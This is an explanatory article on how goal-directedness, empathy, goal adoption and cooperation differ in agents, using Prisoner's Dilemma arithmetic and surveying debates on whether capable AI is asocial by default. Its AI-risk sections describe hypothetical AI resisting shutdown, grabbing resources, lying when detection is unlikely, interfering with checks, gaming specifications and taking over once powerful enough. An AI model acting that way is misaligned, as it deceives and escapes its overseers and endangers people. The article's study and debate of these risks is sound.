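# Goal-directedness, empathy, goal adoption and cooperative disposition in agents

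## Four features of agents and how they differ

Philosophers, psychologists, economists and AI researchers use goal-directedness, empathy, goal adoption and cooperative disposition to describe agents. Goal-directedness is the degree to which the pursuit of some goal explains what an agent does. Empathy is a family of capacities for knowing, sharing and caring about the states of others. An agent adopts a goal when it takes on another agent's goal because the other agent has it. An agent has a cooperative disposition when it has a stable tendency to choose actions that benefit a partner or a group. An agent can have one of these features in full and lack another, though everyday words such as "kind" and "social" don't distinguish between them.

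Much reasoning about advanced AI starts from an asocial agent, one that pursues its goal competently and treats other agents only as means or obstacles. Such an agent has no social motivation, meaning no motive that refers to others for their own sake, such as concern for them, a wish for their approval or loyalty to a group. Whether it is a good model of advanced AI is disputed, and the answer depends partly on which of the four features bring any of the other three with them.

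### Agents, goals and payoffs

In very general terms, an agent is a being with the capacity to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception in analytic philosophy ties this capacity to intentional action, and intentional action to acting for reasons, which involves having a goal and a view about how to attain it. The standard theory adds that the agent's desires, beliefs and intentions cause the action. Critics find this too demanding, since some simple organisms seem to act without representing anything. Daniel Dennett was more permissive, holding that it is appropriate to attribute mental states to something when doing so supports successful predictions of its behaviour. His approach suits a comparison of people, animals and software because it leaves open what goes on inside them. Here, an agent is anything that selects among actions, and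 its goal is the state of affairs its selections tend towards.

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, represents goals with numbers. A payoff is a number for how well a player does in a given outcome. In the strict usage, it covers everything the player cares about, including any concern for others. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adopts this usage in its tests of language models in games. Because the strict usage combines concern for others with the player's own gains, "payoff" below means only what a player itself receives. A player's "objective" is what it tries to maximise, which may include what others receive.

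A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, but all are worse off if none cooperates than if all do. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story of a prosecutor who questions two prisoners in separate cells. Each prisoner can stay silent, which counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, or confess, which counts as defecting. Tewolde and colleagues use the following payoffs, with the agent's own payoff first in each pair.

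| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent cooperates, the agent gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 either way, so two agents who consider only their own payoffs get 1 each when they could have had 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that a player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that defecting is better. Knowing what the other player wants therefore gives it no advantage here.

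The same table has a simpler reading, which makes the later arithmetic easy: cooperating costs the agent 1 and gives the other 2.

### The four features defined

An agent can be goal-directed whatever its goal is. Someone who spends every hour on famine relief and someone who spends every hour collecting stamps may be equally goal-directed. Goal-directedness also differs from skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. By this definition, an agent that builds a second-rate tower because it is bad at measuring blocks can still be fully goal-directed if it did the best that its measuring allowed. Researchers have several formal measures of goal-directedness but, according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness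 in Language Model Agents* (2026), no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents.

We need to distinguish three kinds of empathy before we can usefully ask whether an agent has it. Cognitive empathy is accurate knowledge of what another agent believes, wants or feels, however that knowledge was acquired. Someone who infers from a diagnosis of depression that a patient feels sad has cognitive empathy, even if they feel nothing in response. Affective empathy is feeling something like what one believes the other feels. It differs from catching the mood of a crowd because the empathic person is aware that the feeling is a response to someone else. Empathic concern, which many authors call sympathy or compassion, is being moved to help another because of their situation.

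According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, the link between sharing a person's pain and caring about it is contingent, and psychologists know of cases of each without the other. A person can recognise in a detached way that somebody is in need, feel nothing resembling that person's state, and still care. People in the helping professions sometimes suffer from compassion fatigue, and an observer can be so overwhelmed by another's suffering that they have no concern left for the sufferer. The observer then feels personal distress, a self-oriented emotion.

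Personal distress can look like concern for a partner until the agent can escape the distress without helping. For example, an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma might give no weight to its partner's payoff but suffer a discomfort worth 1.5 when it sees the partner left with nothing. With a cooperating partner, it gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 by defecting, so it cooperates. If it can look away by giving up 0.2, it defects, looks away and gets 3 − 0.2 = 2.8. An agent that cared about the partner would gain nothing by looking away, since the partner would be no better off. Experiments on empathy and helping have to distinguish distress from concern, and older ones often defined empathy too broadly to do so.

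Goal adoption is taking on another agent's goal because it is that agent's goal. Two strangers running for the same train have the same goal, but neither has adopted the other's. A taxi driver who hurries so that a passenger can catch the train has adopted the passenger's goal, and will drop it if the passenger decides to stay in town. The driver does this for the fare, which makes the adoption instrumental; a friend who drives the passenger for the passenger's sake adopts the goal terminally. Adoption is distinct from concern. A parent who refuses a child a third ice cream is concerned for the child but does not adopt the child's goal. A builder can follow a client's plans exactly without caring how the client fares in the house.

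Cooperative disposition concerns what an agent tends to do. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation in AI systems, distinguishes cooperative capabilities (what a system can do) from cooperative propensities (what it tends to do), and notes that some people call propensities dispositions. A negotiator who can work out what the other side will accept and draft terms that both would sign has cooperative capability. Whether she tends to keep to such terms afterwards is a matter of disposition. The foundation's examples of propensities include valuing a certain idea of fairness, seeking social influence over other agents, vengefulness and spite, so a propensity can matter for cooperation without favouring it.

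The foundation also warns against confusing cooperativeness with pure altruism. An agent that always cooperates in Prisoner's Dilemmas can be exploited. It gets 0 in the table above whenever it meets a defector, and few people would deploy it. The definition of a cooperative disposition therefore includes agents that cooperate only as long as others do.

### An agent that cares and defects

Economists have a simple way to put concern into the Prisoner's Dilemma. They let the agent's objective be its own payoff plus the other's payoff multiplied by a weight. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, uses this form and restricts the weight to zero or more. If the weight, written λ (lambda), may also be negative, the same form covers spite:

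objective = own payoff + λ × other's payoff

The agent ignores the other's payoff when λ = 0, values it as much as its own when λ = 1, and counts the other's loss as a gain when λ is below 0. Applying the rule to the table gives these values.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 + 2λ | 3λ |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 1 + λ |

When the other agent cooperates, cooperating is better if 2 + 2λ > 3, which means λ > 1/2. When the other agent defects, cooperating is better if 3λ > 1 + λ, which also means λ > 1/2. So whatever the other does, an agent cooperates if its λ is above 1/2 and defects if it is below. The threshold is what the agent gives up by cooperating (1) divided by what the other gains (2).

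An agent with λ = 0.4 cares about its partner but still defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma in the table, whatever its partner does. If its partner cooperates, the agent values cooperation at 2.8 and defection at 3. If its partner defects, the values are 1.2 and 1.4. In general, the agent helps when the other gains more than two and a half times what the agent gives up, and in this game the partner gains only twice as much. The agent would, for example, give up 1 to bring the partner 3, because it values the partner's 3 at 1.2. Two such agents will defect on each other and both regret the result, since each values mutual cooperation at 2.8 and mutual defection at 1.4.

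A single defection is therefore weak evidence about motives. If the agent chooses well, the defection puts an upper limit on λ that depends on the stakes.

With the payoffs in the table, the agent's choice did not depend on what it expected its partner to do, but usually it does. Suppose the lone cooperator gets −1 instead of 0. Cooperating with a cooperator now requires λ > 1/3, while cooperating with a defector requires λ > 1. An agent with λ = 0.5 will therefore cooperate if it expects cooperation and defect if it expects defection. Its concern for its partner is the same in both cases, but its choice depends on its belief about what the partner will do, so cognitive empathy, or a mistake in it, determines the outcome.

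### Agents that cooperate and do not care

Two agents with λ = 0 both defect in a single game. But suppose they play repeatedly, with a probability δ (delta) of another round after each one, and each cooperates until somebody defects, then defects forever. Game theorists call this strategy GRIM, or the grim trigger. John Nash described it in comments on Flood's early report and noted that it is an equilibrium in the indefinitely repeated game, meaning that neither player gains by departing from it alone.

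The calculation is short. If both keep cooperating, each expects 2 + 2δ + 2δ² and so on, which sums to 2/(1 − δ). If one of them defects now, it gets 3 in this round and then 1 in every later round, which comes to 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ ≥ 1/2. When δ is exactly 1/2, steady cooperation and a defection are both worth 4. When δ is 0.8, the value Tewolde and colleagues chose for their main experiments, steady cooperation is worth 10 and a defection is worth 7.

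The threat is believable because once both agents are defecting, neither gains by going back to cooperation on its own. Neither agent cares about the other or shares its feelings. Each must be able to see what the other did in earlier rounds and must expect the other to keep to the strategy, which is a rather limited form of cognitive empathy. By the definition above, the pair has a cooperative disposition, but it is conditional and disappears if the chance of meeting again drops below 1/2.

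Permanent defection by both players is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so the arithmetic shows that selfish agents can sustain cooperation, not that they will arrive at it. And if both players know which round is the last, standard assumptions about rationality lead them to defect in every round. Nothing deters defection in the last round, so nothing deters it in the round before, and so on back to the first.

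Concern makes repeated cooperation easier. For an agent with weight λ (below 1/2) facing a partner who plays GRIM, the same steps give the condition δ ≥ (1 − 2λ)/(2 − λ). An agent with λ = 0.4, which defects in the single game, needs only a one-in-eight chance of another round to cooperate. Even a spiteful agent with λ = −0.5, which counts every unit its partner loses as half a unit gained, will cooperate if the chance of another round is at least 0.8, because it would lose more from a breakdown than it would gain from hurting its partner. Cooperation becomes impossible to sustain only at λ = −1, where the required probability reaches 1.

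### Knowledge in the hands of a spiteful agent

The model does not support the common idea that cognitive empathy, or understanding others, is halfway to treating them well. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, knowing the partner's payoffs changes nothing for a spiteful agent, which would defect anyway. But that knowledge becomes dangerous if the agent has one more option.

Suppose that after a round the agent can give up 0.3 to spoil one of two things that the partner owns. The partner values one of them at 1 and the other at 0. If an agent with λ = −0.5 can't tell which is which, it has an even chance of spoiling the valued one. It therefore expects to gain 0.25 from spoiling, which is less than the 0.3 it would give up, so it leaves both alone. If it knows which one the partner values, it expects to gain 0.5, so it spoils that one, and the partner loses 1 because the agent correctly understood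 what it values.

In the reverse example, the same knowledge helps the partner. An agent with λ = 0.4 can pay 0.3 to give the partner one of two presents, worth 1 and 0 to the partner. If the agent has to guess which present is worth 1, the partner's expected benefit, weighted by λ, is 0.2, so the agent keeps its money. If it knows, the weighted benefit is 0.4, so it gives the present. The knowledge makes no difference to an agent with λ = 0 in either example, since it would not pay to hurt or to help. Accurate knowledge of others thus strengthens the effect of whatever weight the agent already gives them. The Cooperative AI Foundation makes the related point in *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* that many capabilities relevant to cooperation are dual-use.

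Spite is a social motive under the definition given earlier, because a spiteful agent wants the other's loss as an end in itself. An asocial agent will harm others when doing so is useful to it, but otherwise will not go out of its way to harm them.

### Goal-directedness in each case

So far, every agent has chosen the option its objective ranks highest. Goal-directedness, g, describes how reliably an agent does this. With probability g it takes the highest-ranked option, and otherwise it picks among its options at random. The objective therefore explains all of the agent's behaviour at g = 1 and none of it at g = 0. Everitt and colleagues similarly place an agent's performance on a scale from 0, for random choice, to 1, for full use of its abilities.

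The number g is independent of λ. In the single game, the agent with λ = 0.4 cooperates a quarter of the time at g = 0.5 and never at g = 1, while an agent with λ = 0.6 cooperates three quarters of the time at g = 0.5 and always at g = 1. The spiteful agent that knows what its partner values, and can spoil either thing or do nothing, spoils the valued thing two times in three at g = 0.5 and every time at g = 1, so raising g makes a spiteful agent more harmful, just as it makes a concerned one more helpful.

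Lower goal-directedness (g) makes an asocial agent cooperate more in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, where it cooperates only by accident, but less in the repeated game. Two agents that play GRIM with g = 0.9 each slip in about one round in twenty, and one slip by either ends cooperation for good. Their chance of getting through ten rounds without a slip is about 36 per cent. The Cooperative AI Foundation observes that a propensity such as punitiveness may support cooperation or promote conflict depending on the context. GRIM does both, because its threat of retaliation sustains cooperation until an accidental defection triggers it.

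Some language models may also cooperate by accident. Tewolde and colleagues told each of six models to maximise its own points. The newer models almost always defected in single games, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. In some cases, GPT-4o recognised that one action was best whatever the others did and then randomised anyway, in order to "stay unpredictable". That looks more like a low g than a high λ. It is also hard to attribute the newer models' defections to a lack of concern, because they were following an instruction that set λ to 0.

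### Agents with one feature and without another

The table collects the cases above and adds the limiting case of an agent with goal-directedness alone. "Concern" is short for empathic concern.

| Agent | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with λ = 0 and g = 1, in a single game with a stranger whose wishes it does not know | Goal-directedness | Empathy of any kind, goal adoption, cooperative disposition |
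| Agent with λ = 0.4 in a single Prisoner's Dilemma | Concern | A disposition to cooperate at these stakes |
| Two agents with λ = 0 playing GRIM, with δ of at least 1/2 | Conditional cooperative disposition | Concern, affective empathy |
| Agent with λ = −0.5 that knows what its partner values | Cognitive empathy | Concern |
| Observer overwhelmed by another's pain, who leaves | Affective empathy | Concern |
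| Helper who recognises a need without sharing the feeling | Concern | Affective empathy |
| Builder who follows a client's plans for the fee alone | Instrumental goal adoption | Concern |
| Parent who refuses a child a third ice cream | Concern | Adoption of the child's goal |
| Negotiator who can draft fair terms and breaks them | Cooperative capability | Cooperative disposition |
| Agent with λ = 0.6 and g = 0.1 | Concern | Much goal-directedness |

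Some of these possibilities may be rare, because evolution, upbringing or training on human text could tie the features together in practice. But no definition ties them together, so an asocial agent is a coherent idea. Whether it describes advanced AI is a separate question, and the answer may depend on someone's purpose in using the asocial agent as a model.

For which purposes, if any, is an asocial agent an adequate model of advanced AI? Predicting what an AI system will do requires a model that gets its behaviour right. Cooperation is not by itself evidence against the asocial model, since agents with λ = 0 also cooperate when the game repeats. A planner preparing for the worst can accept a model that is wrong about most systems, provided that safeguards sufficient against an asocial agent are also sufficient against real systems. The spiteful agent is a reason to doubt that they are.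 A designer must decide whether to build an asocial agent at all, and needs to know whether it is possible to build an agent with other motives that last.

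## The case that capable goal pursuit is asocial by default

Some of the best-known writers on AI risk predict that if developers build systems that are very good at reaching goals, those systems will be asocial unless somebody finds out how to give them other motives. This is a much stronger claim than that an asocial agent is a coherent idea.

### A chess robot and two theses

Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from turning it off. More computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to take computing power from other people. It has these reasons even though nobody gave it a wish to survive or to own things. Omohundro compared such a machine to a sociopath fixated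 on chess. He called these tendencies "basic drives" and expected advanced AI systems to have them "unless explicitly counteracted".

Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) turned the idea into two general theses. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence (skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends) could go with more or less any final goal, one the agent has for its own sake. A superintelligence, an agent far more intelligent than any human, might therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on an island or calculating the decimals of pi. His instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones, because these help with almost anything. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

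Together the theses explain how an agent could be dangerous without being hostile. A superintelligence whose goal is to calculate as many decimals of pi as possible has nothing against people, but they might switch it off, and they use matter and energy that could go into computers. It might treat them well for as long as this gets it the most decimals. Bostrom writes that if it came to expect more decimals from destroying them, its behaviour would change at once.

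The orthogonality thesis doesn't imply which goals are likely. It also allows a superintelligence that values human welfare, and Bostrom says that deliberate effort might produce one. The prediction that capable agents will be asocial by default rests on his further remark that the pi calculator is probably easier to build. That seems right if programmers write the goal themselves, since the decimals of pi are easier to specify than human welfare. It is less obvious if a system gets its motives from people. Bostrom considers systems that inherit motives from a human template, but his example is a digital copy of a brain, and he doesn't discuss systems trained on human writing.

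He also describes cases in which an agent would want to change its final goals. An agent that nobody trusts may lose profitable deals, so it could gain by adopting a final goal of honouring its commitments and letting others verify the change. An asocial agent could thus have a selfish reason to stop being entirely asocial, but only if others can inspect its goals.

### Intelligence and moral motivation

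Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, attacked this picture and ridiculed the machine in it as the "Gobbling Psychopath AI". His *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) discusses a machine whose programmers tell it to make people happy and which puts everybody on a dopamine drip. To do this, the machine must be clever enough to overcome all human resistance, so it could surely tell that its programmers didn't mean this. Loosemore argued that a machine that ignored such plain evidence about its instructions would make similar mistakes everywhere, and would be too incompetent to threaten anybody.

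Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, replies to objections of this type in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*. The programmer writes the objective in code, and the computer runs that code. The procedure that finds high-scoring actions doesn't check them against what the programmer had in mind. A machine could therefore understand the programmer's wishes perfectly and not act on them, which is cognitive empathy without goal adoption.

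The reply depends on the objective being written in code. People give language models tasks in ordinary words, so the model's understanding of those words helps determine what it pursues. Loosemore's objection is therefore stronger against a story about a language model.

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), argues against the view that a superintelligence must have morally acceptable goals because superior intelligence brings superior moral ability. He answers that moral understanding does not entail moral motivation. A system could know exactly which acts are wrong and use that knowledge only to predict what people will resent. Some philosophers would say that nobody can fully grasp a moral truth without feeling some motivation to act on it. Bostrom had already pointed out that, even so, a superintelligent agent might have another desire strong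 enough to override the moral one, or might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty full moral understanding requires.

These answers refute the claim that a superintelligence must be moral, but they don't show that the systems people actually build will know what is moral without being motivated to do it.

### Predicting people without feeling for them

An agent that deals with people has to predict them, and Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Sympathetic Minds* that it can do so without acquiring any fellow feeling. He uses "empathy" for one method of prediction. A brain is too complex for anyone to work out its behaviour from scratch, so people use their own brain as a stand-in by putting it into a state like the other person's. He uses "sympathy" for smiling when another person smiles and hurting when another person hurts. His empathy is one way of achieving cognitive empathy, and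 his sympathy is roughly affective empathy together with a motivation to act on it.

Yudkowsky suggests that the evolutionary step from empathy to sympathy was short because the mirroring machinery already existed. A mother who winces when her child winces will help it in many situations that no specific instinct covers. Someone who winces when friends wince will avoid making them angry. This mechanism differs from the weight λ, which adds the other's payoff to an agent's objective. Such a weight could only have evolved once there was a definition of what others want, which shared feeling did not need.

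A computer program can instead model a person using whatever algorithms suit the purpose, and keep that model separate from its own state. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that wants only paperclips and isn't yet strong enough to ignore people. It predicts how people will react to different treatment and picks the treatment it expects to produce the most paperclips. It may display a smile if smiles make people helpful.

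This removes one reason to expect sympathy in machines, but sympathy might still arise in another way. Yudkowsky's agent keeps its model of people strictly separate from whatever produces its own behavior. A language model learns about people by learning to write what they would write, and it uses the same ability to produce its own output, so the separation is much less clear.

Yudkowsky grants that unsympathetic minds might trade with us, keep treaties for fear of reprisals and even cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but he argues that they would only ever see us as means to their own ends.

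### Byrnes's argument from impressive feats

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that we should expect artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be ruthless, not merely that it could be. He expects it to lie, cheat and steal whenever this serves its ends, and not to care whether anyone lives or dies, unless somebody first invents a way to prevent this. He thinks AI development is heading towards such a system even without a reckless race or a careless programmer. Many other people who worry about AI regard it as an odd hypothetical, or as something that such a race or programmer might produce.

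Byrnes begins with achievements such as founding a company and running it for years, or inventing a new branch of science. Random actions would almost never produce such results, so there must be some explanation of how a system finds the actions that do. He claims that only two explanations work in practice.

One explanation for an AI system's abilities is consequentialism, which in alignment writing means searching for actions that bring about the outcomes an agent wants. Reinforcement learning tries actions and favours those that earn a numerical reward, while model-based planning uses a model of the world to compare the outcomes of different actions. The other explanation is imitation, in which developers train a system to predict what a skilled person would do and then have it act on those predictions. Byrnes thinks that language models get almost all of their abilities from imitation.

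Byrnes doesn't expect imitation to make a system ruthless, because most of the people it imitates aren't ruthless. But he also doubts that imitation can take a system far beyond what people have already worked out. Humanity went from the Stone Age to modern science with the same kind of brain and without anyone supplying training data, which he credits to reinforcement learning and planning in human brains. An AI that could do the same would be worth an enormous amount of money, so he expects developers to keep trying until they have one, either by replacing language models with something that relies on search or by modifying language models until they rely on it too. In both cases, he concludes, search will make the system ruthless unless something prevents it.

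### From "bad to lie" to "bad to get caught"

Byrnes says that search turns innocent-sounding objectives into ruthless ones, for example turning "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". Suppose developers penalise an agent for lying, but can only penalise the lies they detect. The agent gains 1 from each lie and loses 10 if the lie is detected, which happens with probability q. It expects 1 − 10q from lying, so it lies whenever q is below 0.1. Raising the penalty to 100 only lowers this threshold to 0.01. The penalty also gives the agent a reason to reduce q, by lying about things that are hard to check or by interfering with the checks.

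An agent that assigns a penalty of 10 to the lie itself would not lie at any value of q. In training, where developers detect most lies, the two agents behave alike, so they can't tell from good behaviour there which one they have. Byrnes expects the one that would lie when detection is unlikely. He argues in *RL & search* that if a supervisor's smile triggers the reward, a system is more likely to end up wanting smiles than wanting to be nice, because smiles are easier to learn about, come closer in time to the reward and accompany it more reliably.

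A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 post objected that looking for chances to cheat might bring less reward than following the rules, if the chances are rare and the punishment severe. The commenter also thought that keeping up two stories takes effort, and that overseers would find an AI much easier to read than people find each other. Byrnes replied that people easily switch between thinking about the plot of a television show and the lives of its actors, and that most people find deceit emotionally draining rather than intellectually hard. He added that a superintelligence could work out what its overseers would be looking for.

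The objection is fair when applied to training, since an agent that never benefits from lying may never learn to consider it. For Byrnes's prediction to come true, the agent would also have to reason its way to lies it had never tried, and he assumes a superintelligence would be inventive enough to do this.

As evidence he points to specification gaming, in which a system gets a high score in a way its programmers did not intend. In one case from a 2018 collection, a graduate student evolved programs to play five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. One program learned to request moves so far away that its opponent crashed, and it won by default. Such cases show that search will use any strategy the objective allows. They are weaker evidence of indifference to people, because that program did not represent people at all.

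### Approval Reward

Byrnes holds that human brains choose actions by reinforcement learning and planning, so he has to explain why most people aren't ruthless. He proposed an explanation in December 2025 in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, developing an idea he had set out a month earlier.

Byrnes's explanation is a hypothesis that the brain has an innate reward function, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, and that one part of it, which he calls Approval Reward, responds to other people. This part makes us feel good when someone paying attention to us seems pleased, and bad when they seem displeased. It then generalises to situations where the other person is absent and we only imagine what they would think. Byrnes attributes many feelings and behaviours to it, including the pursuit of status, the avoidance of blame,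 pride in following norms when nobody is watching and readiness to punish people who break them.

Byrnes does not expect rewarding a robot for good behaviour to have the same effect as Approval Reward. If the owner secretly presses a reward button whenever the robot is seen following the rules, he expects the robot to acquire something like a desire to be noticed following them, because the owner presses the button only when the robot is seen. Approval Reward responds to what a person is thinking. Someone who considers cheating a friend imagines how the friend would take it and feels bad at once, before there is anything to detect. In the numerical example, the penalty of 10 would arrive with the thought of lying, whatever the value of q. Byrnes calls rewards that ignore an agent's thoughts "behaviorist", and says that nearly all reward functions in the research literature are of this type.

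Byrnes also thinks that the standard models of rational agents can't accommodate Approval Reward. A utility maximizer is an idealised agent that gives every outcome a number and takes the action with the highest expected number. The main effect of wanting something is that the agent is more likely to get it, so an agent that values an outcome will also approve of its own desire for that outcome and protect the desire against change. But people want sweets and wish they didn't, or dislike homework and wish they liked it, and they often welcome changes in their values over the years. On Byrnes's account, we endorse the desires that would impress the people we admire. That requires a desire to have effects apart from the actions it leads to, which it does because Approval Reward depends directly on the desire. As far as he can tell, the maximizer models can't produce this under their usual assumptions.

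The qualification about assumptions matters because a utility function can in principle assign value to anything, including the agent's own thoughts. Bostrom's exceptions include an agent whose final goal is to become compassionate. But a maximizer with such a goal would treat its thoughts as another thing to optimize, and might look for the easiest way to have thoughts that score well. People may be able to do this too. A reader of Byrnes's post reported replacing the imagined judge with a fictional character of their choice, and feeling pride in selfish acts ever since. This anecdote is weak evidence, but it describes the failure one would fear in a machine. Byrnes himself is seriously concerned that Approval Reward would not work in an AI.

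The evidence for the hypothesis is mostly that it fits everyday life. Byrnes places the mechanism in hypothetical small groups of cells in the hypothalamus. He believes that Approval Reward is weak in sociopaths, and research into psychopathy has some bearing on that claim. Even if he is wrong about the mechanism, there must be some explanation for why people are capable planners who also care about one another.

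A commenter on the 2026 post thought a more general explanation was enough. The commenter argued that our ancestors did better if they seemed to be good allies, that this pressure made us caring, and that similar pressure would probably make AI systems caring too. Byrnes answers that evolution selected the human reward function itself over many generations, while programmers write the reward function for an AI. They can adjust a few settings by trial and error, but as he points out in *RL & search*, nobody can afford millions of large training runs. If none of the reward functions that programmers know how to write produces concern for others, selecting among them won't produce it either.

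### Are search and imitation the only explanations?

Byrnes does not prove that imitation and search are the only sources of ability. When a reader asked for the argument, he said that if another approach could plausibly lead to superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard. In a reply under the Approval Reward post, he adds human design as a third source, as when programmers gave the chess computer Deep Blue its rules of thumb, but he thinks it has the same limit as imitation. His claim is therefore that search is the only known source of ability that reaches far beyond existing human knowledge. He has not proved this, but decades of AI research have produced no obvious counterexample.

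Systems that combine search and imitation are harder for him to account for. In a comment on the 2026 post, Victor Levoso asks whether a system could learn by imitation the process people use to invent things. People pursue outcomes when they invent, but they still have their social instincts, so a system that imitated the whole process might be a consequentialist agent without being ruthless.

Byrnes answers that language models can imitate a person who knows no category theory, and the same person after a month of study, but not the process of learning it. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and thinks that they would fail to build new sciences. To build on their discoveries, they would have to keep retraining themselves, and they would need some way to choose which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right,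 their errors would accumulate. If they instead kept ideas that passed some test, the test would act as an objective, and with enough retraining its influence would overwhelm whatever they had learned from people.

Another commenter thought it more likely than not that we would "just have nice AIs", because developers could keep training a system's character while it learned other things, and the system could check what it learned against the values it already had, as people do. This reasonably answers the point about dilution, since character training could make up a fixed share of every round. It is less clear whether such training would still work on a system that had changed drastically. The question remains open because neither side describes a working system.

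Present language models already combine imitation with reinforcement learning. In the discussion under his *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, Byrnes considers a problem that takes 20 consecutive correct steps. A model with a 10 per cent chance of getting each step right will solve it, on average, once in 10²⁰ attempts. If reinforcement learning raises that chance to 95 per cent, the model will solve it about 36 per cent of the time. Byrnes concludes that a model can gain a dramatic new ability without learning any new method.

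But the arithmetic also shows how much a change in tendencies can matter over a long task, and motives are tendencies. A commenter argues that most of the information in a model is facts, while its goals and dispositions may take up very little and matter most for safety. Byrnes basically agrees. So even if imitation supplies nearly everything a language model knows, we would still need evidence from the models themselves to know how fast reinforcement learning could weaken the motives the model took from people.

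Recent mathematical results by language models are some evidence against the claim that imitation cannot go far beyond human data. Byrnes replies that mathematicians could understand such results quickly with the concepts they already had. He contrasts them with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and surpassed centuries of human study in 72-hour training runs. This standard is demanding because it compares language models with what humanity as a whole has done over centuries. Byrnes accepts that most mathematicians never add more than a small step to what their field knows.

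He says he would "definitely" be confused if a company trained a system from scratch by reinforcement learning alone and the result was not ruthless. He would "probably" be confused if a language model was still not ruthless after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language.

### Indifferent to what?

Search finds actions that score well on the agent's objective. This makes the agent indifferent to others only if the objective leaves them out.

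Suppose an AI system gets 10 by working with people, who also get 10. If it tries to seize their resources and succeeds, it gets 100 and they lose 1,000. If it fails, both sides get 0. An agent with λ = 0 will make the attempt once its chance of success, p, is above 0.1, so a rise in its power can lead to an attempt without any change in its motives. If λ = 0.09, cooperation is worth 10.9 to the agent, while even certain success is worth only 100 − 90 = 10, so it will never make the attempt. This λ is far below the 1/2 that the single Prisoner's Dilemma required, because here people would lose ten times as much as the agent would gain.

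A little concern would thus do a lot of good if the agent's objective contains what is good for people. If it instead contains a measurement, such as how happy people report being, the agent will look for ways to raise the reports. Byrnes's case rests on this difficulty. He says in *RL & search* that nobody knows how to write code that defines a real-world objective an agent could ruthlessly maximise with good results. He does not think a trained model could replace that code either. When researchers searched for the pictures that an image classifier would score highest, they got bizarre images unlike any real photograph. He expects something similar from an agent that maximises its score from a model trained to judge kindness.

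A commenter on the 2026 post was more hopeful, arguing that a planner maximises an evaluation of its own picture of the world, and that this evaluation could respond to learned concepts such as loyalty or keeping promises. The commenter admitted that a planner might find plans that look loyal to it and are not, but argued that an agent that acts competently in the real world needs ways to avoid fooling itself about its plans, and that these might protect its idea of loyalty too. The weakness of this suggestion is that a planner that misjudges the strength of a bridge will find out when the bridge falls, but one that misjudges what loyalty requires may never see anything go wrong.

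Byrnes thinks there is probably a way to build an agent that searches and also cares about others, because humans do both, though he can't rule out that kindness depends on growing up in a human body among other people. He calls an agent ruthless if it has no intrinsic concern for people. He therefore rejects the suggestion that real systems are safe because they are imperfect maximizers or have many goals. A ruthless agent can still make plenty of mistakes, and one that wants paperclips, staples and other office supplies is no safer for people than one that wants only paperclips.

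Some people would accept that absence because they think laws and markets make good behaviour the best policy even for a selfish agent. Byrnes agrees that this will hold at first, and that companies will make a lot of money from such systems. But he expects the systems to become more numerous and more capable until they are able to take over. In the example above, p passes 0.1 at that point.

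## The case that self-interested agents cooperate when it pays

Many game theorists and economists consider an agent's situation before its motives. An agent without social motivation will cooperate whenever cooperating is its best choice. Repeated dealings, a reputation, an enforceable contract or a commitment that others can see may each be enough to make cooperating the best choice. If that is right, people who want advanced AI systems to cooperate can work on the systems' incentives without changing their motives.

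### Axelrod's tournaments

Two selfish players can sustain cooperation if they are likely enough to meet again, but they can't work out from this how to play against an opponent whose strategy they don't know. Robert Axelrod, an American political scientist, held two computer tournaments around 1980 to find out which strategies work. Game theorists sent in programs, and each program played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against all the others. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, won the first tournament against 13 rivals. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod published an analysis and then held a second tournament with 62 entries. Tit for tat won again, although the new entrants knew it had won the first.

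Tit for tat can't outscore its opponent in any single match, because it defects only after its opponent does. It won on total points by getting many other programs to cooperate with it. In the first tournament, the top eight programs were the only ones that never defected first.

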